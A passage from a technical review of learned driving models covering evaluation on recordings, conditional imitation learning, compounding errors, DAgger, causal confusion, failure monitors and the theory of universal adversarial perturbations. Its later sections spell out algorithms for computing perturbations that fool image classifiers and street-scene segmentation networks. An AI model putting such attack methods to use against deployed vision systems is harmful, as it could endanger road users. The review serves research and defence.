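| Nine frames | 0.411 | 84.6% |
| Ordinary convolutional encoder with LSTM | 0.419 | 84.5% |
| The same, with speed added | 0.449 | 84.2% |
| FCN-LSTM | 0.430 | 84.1% |

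The full model was right 84.1% of the time, but a model given only the car's previous speed, with no image, was right 80.1% of the time. Speed alone therefore accounts for 38 of the 42 percentage points between random guessing and the full model. The short prediction time explains much of this, because a car that is stopped at a red light or moving at 50 km/h will almost certainly still be stopped or moving a third of a second later.

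The speed-only result shows that a model can score 80% on this test without any information about where the road goes, so a score a few points higher is weak evidence that a model uses the image well. The other models may still have used the road. The one-frame network had no speed input, so its 82.0% must have come from the picture. But a model can estimate speed from a single picture (a bumper two metres ahead usually means the car has stopped), and more directly from a sequence of frames. Giving the convolutional network with memory the measured speed in addition to the frames did not improve its accuracy, perhaps because the frames already supplied that information.

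*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) ran the trained models on BDDV's validation clips and broke down their accuracy by action. FCN-LSTM was right in 83.3% of cases overall but only 50.7% of turns. A version without memory was right in 78.0% of cases overall and 32.4% of turns. Both scored about 90% on straight driving.

### Segmentation as an extra task

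Xu and colleagues worried that small details, such as a distant traffic light, would be hard to learn from the driver's actions alone. They therefore also trained the network on semantic segmentation, which means labeling every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The labels came from a separate set of images, and the two tasks had equal weight. They called this privileged training because the network needs the labels only during training.

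The extra task should be unnecessary with plenty of data, so they tested it on just 1,000 clips. Accuracy was 71.3% without segmentation and 72.4% with it. A modular alternative, which first segmented the image and then predicted the action from the labels alone, reached 61.7%. The 1.1-point gain from segmentation is small, and the team reported only one figure for each method, so they did not show how much accuracy varies between training runs. They also showed individual scenes in which only the network with segmentation responded to a red light far ahead.

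### A policy that never drove

Xu and colleagues acknowledged that they never ran their policy in the real world or in simulation. All their results are open-loop, so they do not show whether the model could keep a car on the road.

Codevilla and colleagues studied how much this matters by training 45 steering models and testing them both on recordings and in CARLA. They compared each model's squared steering error with the share of trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between the two had a magnitude of only 0.39. It rose to 0.77 when the recordings included views from side cameras, which show situations that a good driver rarely gets into. Two of the models had similar errors on recordings, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them.

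Both problems have persisted in newer systems. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that planners tested on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, relied mainly on data about the car's own motion when they had access to it. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes about 75% of nuScenes as simple straight driving, and reports that the error of VAD, a planner, rose by more than 800% when its speed input was set to zero. Such a planner may be harder to mislead through its camera, but only because it makes little use of the camera. According to *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), it is still unclear whether tests on recordings reflect how well a model drives.

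### Giving the network a command

Neither DAVE-2 nor FCN-LSTM had any way of taking directions. At a junction, the same image can precede a left turn, a right turn or neither, depending on the driver's destination. Pomerleau had already noticed that his network could swing between two directions at a fork. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, added the missing information as a command $c$ (follow the road, or turn left, turn right or go straight at the next intersection). During recording, the driver pressed a button to indicate the intended direction. Training then minimised

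$$\sum_i \ell\big(F(o_i,c_i;\theta),\,a_i\big),$$

where $o_i$ is the camera image and the car's speed, $a_i$ the driver's steering and acceleration, and $\ell$ the squared error. Once trained, the network takes its commands from a passenger or a route planner.

The team tried two designs. The simpler one takes the command as an additional input, which the network may learn to ignore. The branched design has shared layers that process the image and speed, followed by a separate set of final layers for each command. The command selects which set produces the output.

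They found that side cameras were not enough to teach recovery, so while a person drove, software sometimes added a false steering signal that pushed the car gradually off course, and the person corrected it. The network learned from the corrections, not the false signal. Only about 12 minutes of the two hours of training data contained such disturbances, partly because driving against them was exhausting.

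The networks learned in one CARLA town and then drove in both that town and a new one. The table gives the percentage of trips they completed in time.

| Network | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | 26% |
| Direction to the destination instead of a command | 24% | 30% |
| Command as an extra input | 78% | 52% |
| Branched | 88% | 64% |
| Branched, without steering disturbances | 56% | 22% |
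| Branched, without varied image quality in training | 80% | 0% |

The last row refers to random changes to the brightness, contrast, blur and noise of the training images. Without them, the network completed no trips in the new town, although it still did well in the training town. In the training town, the network without commands drove further between infractions than the branched one (5.76 km against 2.34 km), but the team pointed out that the former did not have to reach a destination and usually took simpler routes.

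The team also trained a one-fifth-scale truck in a residential area. On a route with 14 intersections, the branched network missed no turns and needed an average of 0.67 interventions per run. A version trained without the steering disturbances needed 8.67.

### CILR and CILRS

CILRS, the network in the red-light experiment, is a larger successor of this design. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues replaced the original eight convolutional layers with ResNet34, a much deeper network pretrained on ImageNet. ResNet34 reduces an image of 200 by 88 pixels to 512 values, and a small separate network turns the measured speed into another 128. The control layers combine the two sets to produce the steering and acceleration. They trained CILRS to minimise absolute error instead of squared error, because absolute error had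 corresponded better to driving success in the 2018 comparison.

CILRS has a second output, which estimates the car's current speed from the image values alone and is not a driving command. CILR is the same network without this output. The output is meant to counter a bias in the recordings. A car that is standing still usually stays still in the next frame, so a network can learn that zero speed means no acceleration, and never set off again after stopping. Training the network to estimate speed from the image encourages it to use visual cues for when to stop or go.

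In a new town with new weather and no traffic, CILRS completed 90% of trips and CILR 66%. In regular traffic the rates were nearly equal, at 56% for CILRS and 54% for CILR. Both networks imitated an automated expert that obeyed traffic lights, whereas the human driver in the 2017 recordings had ignored them. CILRS only partly learned to stop at red lights. After training on ten hours of driving, and without any perturbation, it crossed lights on red 47% of the time on empty streets in the training town, compared with 83% for the 2017 network.

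## How learned driving models fail outside their training data

CILRS ran red lights even when it was not under attack. A model's own steering can produce unfamiliar views, as can bad weather and strange junctions.

### How small errors compound

Ordinary machine learning theory assumes that a model's outputs do not affect its later inputs. Driving breaks this assumption. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can then grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability $e$ per step when it sees the views that the expert saw. Over a drive of $T$ steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1, the bound is

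$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 e,$$

where $J(\hat\pi)$ is the expected total cost when the model drives and $J(\pi^*)$ the cost when the expert does.

The $T^2$ term comes from counting the steps that follow the first mistake. That mistake may take the car to the edge of the lane, where the expert never drove. The error rate $e$ doesn't measure the model's behaviour there, so in the worst case every remaining step is also wrong. A first mistake at step 1 then leads to $T$ wrong steps, one at step 2 leads to $T-1$, and so on. Each has a probability of about $e$, so the expected number of wrong steps is roughly $eT^2/2$.

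The table gives the expected number of wrong steps for a model that issues ten commands a second and errs once in 10,000 steps on views from the expert's driving. It covers three assumptions about what happens after a mistake.

| Length of drive | Next step is normal | Car recovers after five steps | Car never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (600 steps) | 0.06 | 0.3 | 17.7 |
| 2 minutes (1,200 steps) | 0.12 | 0.6 | 69.3 |

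Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first two figures and nearly quadruples the third. The average of 17.7 comes from uneven outcomes. About 94% of the one-minute drives contain no mistake, and in the other 6% the car is lost for half a minute on average, so a short test could easily miss these failures.

### DAgger and its assumptions

The obvious remedy is to show the model what the expert would do after the model's mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced an algorithm for this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). DAgger first trains a model on the expert's driving. The model then drives, sometimes sharing control with the expert, while the expert gives the correct action for every situation the model reaches. DAgger adds these labelled situations to all the earlier data, trains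 a new model and repeats.

After enough rounds, at least one of the models satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uTe_N + O(1).$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. The value $e_N$ is the lowest average error that a single model of the chosen type could achieve over the situations visited across all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with $T$. If the expert can always recover within five steps, $u$ is about 5 and the cost grows in proportion to $T$, as in the middle column of the table.

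This guarantee requires an expert who can label any situation the model gets into and recover from it. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound can again grow with $T^2$. Some model of the chosen type must also fit the expert's labels on all the collected data. This is harder than fitting good driving alone, so $e_N$ may exceed $e$. The proof also requires a learning method whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Simple linear models can meet this condition, but deep networks are not guaranteed to.

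Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart that steers badly falls off. Their model was linear and took 25-by-19-pixel images as input. Extra laps of expert driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no examples of recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

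Pan, Cheng and colleagues ran the comparison on a real one-fifth-scale car in *Learning Deep Neural Network Control Policies for Agile Off-Road Autonomous Driving*. The car lapped a dirt track about 3 metres wide for one minute, receiving 50 commands a second, so $T$ was 3,000. Networks trained only on the expert's driving completed, on average, 51% of the intended time steps with 6,000 training samples, 53% with 9,000 and 69% with 12,000. Networks trained with DAgger completed 100% with each of these amounts of data.

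However, each network had only three test runs, and a network trained on just 3,000 samples of expert driving also completed every run. It had learned the throttle poorly and drove at 5 metres per second instead of 6, which left more room for steering errors.

The expert in this experiment was a computer program that had sensors worth more than $6,000 and could label any situation instantly. Pan and colleagues point out that human drivers rely on feeling how the car responds, so the labels they give while the network is driving tend to be biased and inconsistent. Pan and colleagues conclude that DAgger with a human expert can be as bad as plain imitation.

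### Is the square unavoidable?

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the amount of expert data needed for behaviour cloning, which is imitation learning from recordings alone, can grow only in proportion to the length of the drive. Their result assumes an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, a class of models that includes the expert's policy, and one set of parameters for every time step. Training must also use the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model for giving the expert's action a low probability. They also found that querying the expert during training offers no advantage in general without further assumptions about the models.

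The results are worse for continuous quantities such as steering. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the vehicle or robot is stable by itself. The instability comes from feedback between the physical system and an imperfect imitator. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that the more favourable results rely on measures of error that are impractical for continuous control, although Foster and colleagues also found that error did not grow with task length in a simulated walking robot.

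These results describe what can happen, and no one has shown that errors grow exponentially in ordinary road driving. Both 2025 papers still favour training on more than perfect demonstrations. NVIDIA's side cameras and the false steering signals in the 2017 conditional imitation experiments were practical ways of doing this.

### Causal confusion

A model may also learn the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) opens with the example of a network that learns to brake from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the recordings almost perfectly by braking when the light is on, but when it drives by itself, the light never comes on because nobody has braked. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to learn to brake for a pedestrian in the road,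 and it drives better.

DAVE's designers had feared a similar problem with successive frames. De Haan and colleagues tested for this problem in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In Pong, they displayed that action as a small symbol on the screen. The network given the symbol predicted the expert's moves on unseen recordings more accurately than the network without it, but scored fewer points when it played.

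For driving, they cite another group's experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which only one of two networks received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the exact ratio means little, but the network that did worse on recordings drove better on all three measures. De Haan and colleagues regard this as strong evidence of causal confusion. The evidence is less direct than the Pong result, because a network can learn many things from past positions besides the driver's last action.

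Their remedy trains one network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs. It then finds which inputs to use by running the network on the task or by asking the expert about cases where different choices of inputs lead to different actions. In the simpler tasks this took tens of trial runs. They did not test it on driving, and it requires inputs that separate neatly into distinct factors, so it can't be applied directly to camera pixels.

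### When more data made driving worse

Codevilla and colleagues found a version of causal confusion in the 2019 study that introduced CILRS. In recorded driving, a car that is standing still is nearly always still a moment later. Their networks relied too heavily on this correlation, and some stopped and never set off again. The team called this the inertia problem and counted a trip as an instance if the network had not applied the throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out.

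In one study, researchers trained driving networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. With more data, a larger share of trips failed because the car stopped and did not start again, and in most conditions the networks trained on 10 hours performed best. Most driving is uneventful, so another 90 hours from the same simulated town mainly added similar examples. The networks also reacted better to common car models and colours than to rare ones.

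Dense traffic reduced CILRS's trip completion rate more than new surroundings did. On empty streets, it completed 97% of trips in the training town and 90% in the new town with new weather. In dense traffic, it completed 42% in the training town and 24% in the new one.

The random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training images, also affected how the model failed. The team trained two copies of CILRS that differed only in the seed. One tended to run into other vehicles, while the other often stopped for no reason and ran out of time. An attack tested on a single trained copy may therefore succeed partly because of weaknesses specific to that copy.

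### Searching for failures in light, weather and occlusion

Waiting for driving models to fail by chance is slow and dangerous, so researchers began to search for failures deliberately. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) compared several networks trained for the same task. They used gradients to alter an image until one network disagreed with the others, while also trying to activate units that earlier tests had left inactive. For driving, they used three variants of DAVE-2 and allowed only changes that resemble natural ones, such as darkening the whole image or covering part of it with a rectangle. In one case, a slightly darker image made a network steer towards a guardrail.

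Disagreement is a convenient test because nobody has to label the correct answer. It misses any mistake that all the networks share.

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Pei and colleagues (2018) needed only one network at a time to find errors. They added synthetic rain and fog to images, blurred them, and changed their brightness, contrast and geometry. Rain does not change the road's course, so the steering angle should stay nearly the same. They counted an error when the squared change in angle exceeded a chosen multiple of the network's mean squared error on the original images. They found thousands of such errors across three leading entries in a steering competition run by the online school Udacity.

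Both tests were open-loop, so they identified wrong commands but not whether those commands would have led to crashes. The number of errors also depends on the chosen threshold, as it does for attacks. A test of steering alone does not measure whether a model slows down in fog, as a careful driver would.

### Monitors for unfamiliar input

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a monitor called SelfOracle to detect when a driving model is in a situation it may not be able to handle. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on normal driving rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy is a warning sign.

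SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures, up to six seconds ahead, in Udacity's simulator under changes of light and weather that were absent from the driving networks' training data. That would often be enough time to slow down or alert a driver, but SelfOracle missed the other 23% of failures.

A monitor's designers can partly choose its false-alarm rate. SelfOracle's developers fitted a probability distribution to the errors from normal driving and set the alarm threshold to give the rate they wanted. A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. If a car checks ten images a second, even one false alarm per 1,000 images would interrupt it about every 100 seconds, unless the monitor averages over time. The chosen rate also holds only while normal driving resembles the data used to set the threshold.

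### Aggressive traffic and poor visibility

Newer planners use several cameras and learn from much larger datasets, but other road users can still create situations outside their training data. In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) tested two end-to-end planners, VAD and UniAD, in a closed loop on 500 segments of real traffic. Each segment ran twice. In the first run, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements while the system saved the planner's path. Before the second run, a prediction model generated 32 paths for one nearby vehicle, and the system chose the one that best combined plausibility, smoothness and an early collision with the planner's saved path.

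UniAD completed 86.7% of the segments in ordinary traffic and 39.8% with the aggressive vehicle. VAD fell from 80.6% to 40.8%. Part of the difficulty may have been visual, because the camera images were generated and UniAD's object-detection score was 18.5 on generated images, compared with 37.9 on real ones. This affected both runs, so it does not explain the drop between them, but better images might have given the planners more chance to react. The scoring also rewards collisions without checking whether a good driver could have avoided them.

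Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Challenger*, discarded any scene in which the aggressive vehicle hit something or the tested car could not safely follow its originally recorded path. In open-loop tests on the remaining scenes, UniAD's planned paths still led to a collision in 3.95% of samples, up from 0.29% on the original recordings, and VAD's in 7.05%, up from 0.26%. Redrawing the original scenes with the same image generator gave collision rates of only 0.32% and 0.37%, so artificial pictures account for little of the increase. Many of the scenes in which one planner failed also caused others to fail. In one of them, UniAD expected a car in the right-hand lane to turn right, as such cars usually had in its training data.

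The best-known case on public roads involves poor visibility. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas with the driver-assistance system sold as Full Self-Driving. It had identified four crashes in which the system was in use and the car entered an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately, as a monitor like SelfOracle is designed to do. Four crashes cannot establish a rate, and drivers, who are supposed to supervise the system, also see badly in glare and fog.

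### Why robustness to one failure need not carry over

Natural failures and computed perturbations are both possible because training constrains a network's behavior only on images like those it was trained on. Both can also involve misleading cues. ALVINN's dirt-road network swerved when the ditch beside the road changed sides, and an attacker may be able to produce a faint version of whatever cue a network relies on.

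Synthetic fog has a few adjustable settings, such as density and colour, whereas an attacker can separately adjust each of the 52,800 colour values in an image that CILRS receives. A network trained on every density of fog has learned to ignore only a small family of changes and may remain sensitive to almost any other combination. Conversely, training a network to withstand changes of up to 2 in each pixel value prepares it for no more than the faintest haze, because real fog can turn a dark road surface light grey, a change many times larger.

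Training a model to recover from mistakes has a similar limit. It helps when the car has drifted towards the verge but the camera still gives a clear view of the road. A universal perturbation alters every frame, including those the model needs to steer back, so the car can leave its lane even if errors don't compound. A monitor that checks for unfamiliar scenes may not help either. When no pixel value changes by more than 2, the image still looks like an ordinary street, and an autoencoder could reconstruct it about as well as before. This is one reason researchers have built separate detectors for deliberate attacks.

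## The discovery of universal perturbations and why they exist, 2017 to 2020

Early attacks on image classifiers fitted each perturbation to one image, and it worked poorly on others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested how well perturbations worked on new images using CaffeNet, a photograph classifier. They limited each perturbation to a Euclidean length of 2,000, about 4% of an average image's length. Random perturbations of that size changed the labels of 10% of new photographs. A perturbation from their own algorithm changed 85%, far more than one computed for a single randomly chosen photograph or the sum of many such perturbations. They released the work in 2016 and presented it at a computer vision conference in 2017.

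### How the algorithm works

The algorithm uses a set of images $X$ to build a single pattern $\tau$ whose size is at most $\epsilon$. It starts with $\tau = 0$ and goes through the images in turn. The network gives each image $x$ a label $k(x)$.

1. Add the current pattern to the next image $x_i$. If the label already changes, move on to the next image.
2. If it does not, find the smallest extra push that changes it:
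$$\Delta\tau_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad k(x_i+\tau+r) \neq k(x_i).$$
3. Add the push to the pattern and project the result back into the budget, which means replacing it with the closest pattern that the budget allows. If the budget limits each pixel value, this cuts any value beyond $\pm\epsilon$ back to $\pm\epsilon$. If it limits the Euclidean length, this shrinks the whole pattern.
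4. After a full pass, measure the fooling rate, which is the share of images in $X$ whose labels change. Stop if it has reached the target. Otherwise go through the images again.

The algorithm usually takes several passes because a push that works for one image can undo the effect on another. For step 2, the team used DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary between labels. Because it relies on these boundaries, the algorithm does not apply unchanged to a steering network.

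The algorithm looks for a pattern that is small enough, not the smallest one, and its result depends on the order of the images. Five runs on the classifier GoogLeNet, each with the images in a different order, gave five patterns that were almost perpendicular to one another (their normalised inner products were at most 0.1). A network therefore has many universal perturbations.

### Fooling rates, image counts and transfer

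For six classifiers, the team computed patterns that changed each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The table gives the fooling rates on the 50,000 photographs kept for testing.

| Network used to compute the pattern | Fooling rate on that network | Range on the other five networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
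| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

The fooling rates on the new photographs were within two percentage points of those on the photographs used to compute the patterns, so the patterns were not specific to the photographs they came from. A pattern computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 labels, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. The fooling rate counts every change of label, whether or not the original label was correct, so it differs from the loss of accuracy.

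The transfer rates are much higher than the 4% Deng and colleagues found when they reused image-specific perturbations between steering networks. But any change among 1,000 labels counts as a success here, while Deng and colleagues counted only large changes in steering.

Most of the altered images received one of a few dominant labels. The team suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. They also retrained VGG-F on photographs containing a mixture of ten universal patterns. A new pattern computed for the retrained network still fooled it on 76.2% of images, and the rate was 80.0% after a second round of retraining.

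### The linear case

A linear model shows how one pattern can work on every image. Suppose a steering model computes $f(x) = w\cdot x$, a weighted sum of its $n$ pixel values. Adding $\tau$ changes the output by

$$f(x+\tau)-f(x) = w\cdot\tau.$$

The shift does not depend on the image $x$, so it is the same for every frame. Each term $w_i\tau_i$ is at most $\epsilon|w_i|$, so the gradient-sign pattern $\tau = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ produces the largest possible shift, $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. The gradient is $w$ for every image, so the same perturbation is best for all of them.

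For comparison, suppose that each pixel value changes by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. The average shift is zero, with a standard deviation of $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. The ratio between the best pattern's shift and this standard deviation is

$$\frac{\sum_i |w_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}},$$

which equals $\sqrt{n}$ if all the weights have the same magnitude. A colour image of 160 by 320 pixels has 153,600 values, so the best pattern shifts the output by about 392 times the standard deviation that random noise of equal size produces. Unequal weights reduce the advantage. If the weights follow a bell curve, the ratio is about 313, and if only 1% of the inputs have any weight, it is about 39.

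A single pattern pushes every image towards the same label in a linear classifier with two labels, so it changes at most half the labels if the two classes are equally common. A steering model has no such limit, because one pattern can shift the steering to the right on every frame.

### Where real networks depart from it

In a deep network, the gradient $g(x)$ changes from image to image. A small pattern $\tau$ shifts the output by about $g(x)\cdot\tau$, so a pattern that matches the gradient for one image may not match it for the next. With many inputs, however, even a weak match can produce a large shift. If all the entries of the gradient have the same magnitude and the pattern has the right sign for a share $q$ of them, the shift is $(2q-1)\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations of random noise. For the 153,600 inputs above, a share of 55% gives a shift of about 39 standard deviations. A universal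 perturbation therefore requires only that the gradients for different images be weakly but consistently similar.

This calculation still assumes that the output changes in a straight line as the pattern grows. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of one-step attacks as evidence that networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing exactly where a network's output bends along a line between two images. An ordinary image and its gradient-sign version lay on different linear pieces, and the output bent more often in the gradient-sign direction than in a random one. This disproves the linear explanation in its strict form. But counting the bends does not measure how sharp they are, so the output may still be close enough to a straight line for the attack to work.

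### Curved boundaries between labels

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined whether the classifier's decision boundary, the surface where two labels have equal scores, is similar near different images. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is perpendicular to this surface, so it shows which way the nearest boundary faces. If the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, a universal pattern would have to be about as large as random noise that has the same effect. To fool CaffeNet on most images, random noise needs a length of about 20,000, ten times that of the universal pattern.

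They collected these perpendiculars for many photographs and found that most lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random combination of the 100 most important directions, scaled to a length of 2,000, changed the labels of nearly 38% of other photographs. The shared directions therefore explain some of the effect, though the algorithm reached 85%.

In a follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) attributed much of the remaining vulnerability to the boundary's curvature. Suppose an image is 1 unit from the boundary. If the boundary is flat, moving the image parallel to it never changes the label. If the boundary bends around the image so that the label's region lies inside a circle of radius 10, the same movement changes the label after at most $\sqrt{10^2-9^2} \approx 4.4$ units in either direction, so the limit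 of one half for two-label linear classifiers no longer applies.

They proved a general version of this. Suppose the boundary has a curvature of at least $\kappa$ around almost every image, along most directions in a shared set of $m$ dimensions. Then there is a universal perturbation with a length of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{m}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}},$$

measured in units of the distance from an image to the boundary. The theorem also predicts that random vectors drawn from the shared set will work as universal perturbations.

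They tested the prediction on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. They estimated the most curved shared directions from 100 images and drew random vectors from them. These vectors were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most images, yet they fooled it on nearly 85% of new images. The original algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to do about as well. LeNet and a second network also shared some of the most curved directions, which would help explain transfer. The variety of directions would explain why retraining on ten patterns had so little effect.

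The curvature explanation is also consistent with the weak effect of random noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) had shown that a classifier resists random noise if its boundary is not too curved. The boundary is nearly flat in most directions, so random noise has only a small component along the few curved directions that matter. But this theory is about classification labels, so it does not directly explain why one pattern can change a driving model's steering on most frames.

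### Directions that a layer amplifies most

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, did not use labels at all to compute their patterns. They looked for the pattern that most disturbs one of the network's hidden layers. If $J(x)$ is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each value in the layer changes with each pixel value, a small pattern changes the layer by about $J(x)\tau$. They therefore maximised

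$$\sum_j \|J(x_j)\,\tau\|_q^q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tau\|_\infty = \epsilon$$

over a small batch of images $x_j$. The exponent $q$ controls how much the largest changes in the layer count. The solution is a singular vector of the combined Jacobians, the direction that the layer amplifies most. In the linear steering model, every Jacobian is simply $w$, and the solution is again $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ or its negative.

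For 64 images, the combined matrix for one layer of VGG-19 would fill about 30 terabytes. The researchers avoided storing it by using the power method, which multiplies the matrix by only one vector at a time. With a budget of 10, the resulting patterns fooled VGG-19 on 60% of 50,000 photographs, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet50 on 44%. Patterns computed from 16 images instead of 64 still fooled VGG-19 on 56%. In the researchers' comparison, the original algorithm took about ten minutes on 128 images to reach a fooling rate of roughly 20%, while their method took about one minute on 32 images to reach roughly 60%.

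The most effective patterns came from early layers and looked like dense arrangements of edges. The VGG-19 pattern fooled VGG-16 and ResNet50 more often than their own patterns did. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested that a pattern full of false edges disrupts many networks because most networks learn to detect edges.

They also suggested gauging a network's robustness by the singular value, which measures how strongly the layer amplifies the pattern. The evidence for this is weak. Layers with larger singular values did not reliably give better patterns than other layers in the same network. They reported that larger values roughly corresponded to higher fooling rates when comparing networks, but VGG-16 had a larger value than VGG-19 in all four layers listed for both, and its best pattern fooled fewer images. Later researchers have continued the approach, for example in *Sparse and Transferable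 Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024).

### Patterns as features that outweigh the image

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argued in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that images act like noise on universal perturbations, the reverse of how people usually think of adversarial perturbations. (This is a different group from the one behind *UniAda*.) They gave a network an image alone, a perturbation alone and the two added together, and recorded the scores for all 1,000 labels each time. The input whose separate scores correlate more strongly with the combined scores had more influence.

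They first checked the method on pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the combined picture received the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases it was the photograph whose scores correlated more strongly with the combined scores. They then computed a universal pattern designed to make VGG-19 label everything "sea lion". When they added it to a photograph, the combined scores correlated strongly with the pattern's scores and hardly at all with the photograph's. When they added moderate random noise instead, the scores stayed close to those of the original photograph, with a correlation of 0.91. Image-specific perturbations also behaved like noise when tested alone, which suggests that they work only in combination with their image. Universal patterns without a target label also influenced the combined scores more than the photograph did, but by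 a smaller margin.

If photographs act only as background noise, the attacker should not need the network's training images. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by computing patterns from three other photograph collections, which worked almost as well as patterns from the training images. However, patterns computed from plain white images or random noise worked less well, which is evidence that the content of photographs contributes something beyond noise.

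The "sea lion" features were also largely specific to one network. The pattern made for VGG-16 changed 83% of the labels on VGG-19, but VGG-19 classified only 14% of the images as sea lions. On ResNet-152, the pattern changed 37% of the labels, and the network classified only 0.01% of the images as sea lions.

### The same directions for recognition and attack

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, had already connected curvature with features. They found the most curved shared directions for each label and recorded how the label's score changed as they moved an image along one of them. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, adding a faint diamond-shaped stripe pattern turned a deer, and most other pictures, into a "frog". The curve of the frog score had almost the same shape for every picture and was merely higher or lower overall. The score was therefore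 close to

$$f(x) \approx G(\text{amount of the stripe pattern in } x) + H(\text{everything else in } x).$$

The effect of the pattern hardly depends on the rest of the image, as in the linear model. But here $G$ is a curve that rises on both sides instead of a straight line, so subtracting the stripes also makes the network classify the image as a frog.

Jetley and colleagues then kept only the components of the images along chosen directions. The networks often kept most of their accuracy with a few highly curved directions, while the flattest ones were of little use for recognition. Several kinds of attack, including the original universal one, were concentrated in the same curved directions. The researchers concluded that networks are vulnerable along these directions because they use them for recognition. Directions derived from gradients alone gave much the same results as those derived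 from curvature.

This suggests that the explanations based on curvature, singular vectors and features largely describe the same fact, that a network responds to certain directions in much the same way whatever the image. Zhang and colleagues did not think that curvature was necessary to explain this. The experiments described here all concern classifiers, and none cleanly separates the three explanations. The singular-vector account is the easiest to apply to steering because it does not need labels. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) still treats universal patterns as evidence of systemic weaknesses that an attacker can exploit regardless of the input.

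### Removing pedestrians from street scenes

Researchers extended universal perturbations to street scenes within months of the first paper. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) attacked FCN-8s, a semantic segmentation network, in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*. It was not obvious that this would work, because each input pixel affects the labels of many output pixels, so an attacker cannot choose a separate perturbation for each label.

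Their method averages the gradient over all training images and takes repeated small steps:

$$\tau \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\Big\{\tau - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_x J\big(f(x_k+\tau),\,y_k\big)\Big)\Big\}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of images, $\alpha$ is the step size, $y_k$ is the output the attacker wants for image $x_k$, and $J$ measures the distance between the model's output and $y_k$. Clipping keeps every value of the pattern within $\pm\epsilon$. The method needs only a loss with a gradient, not a boundary between labels.

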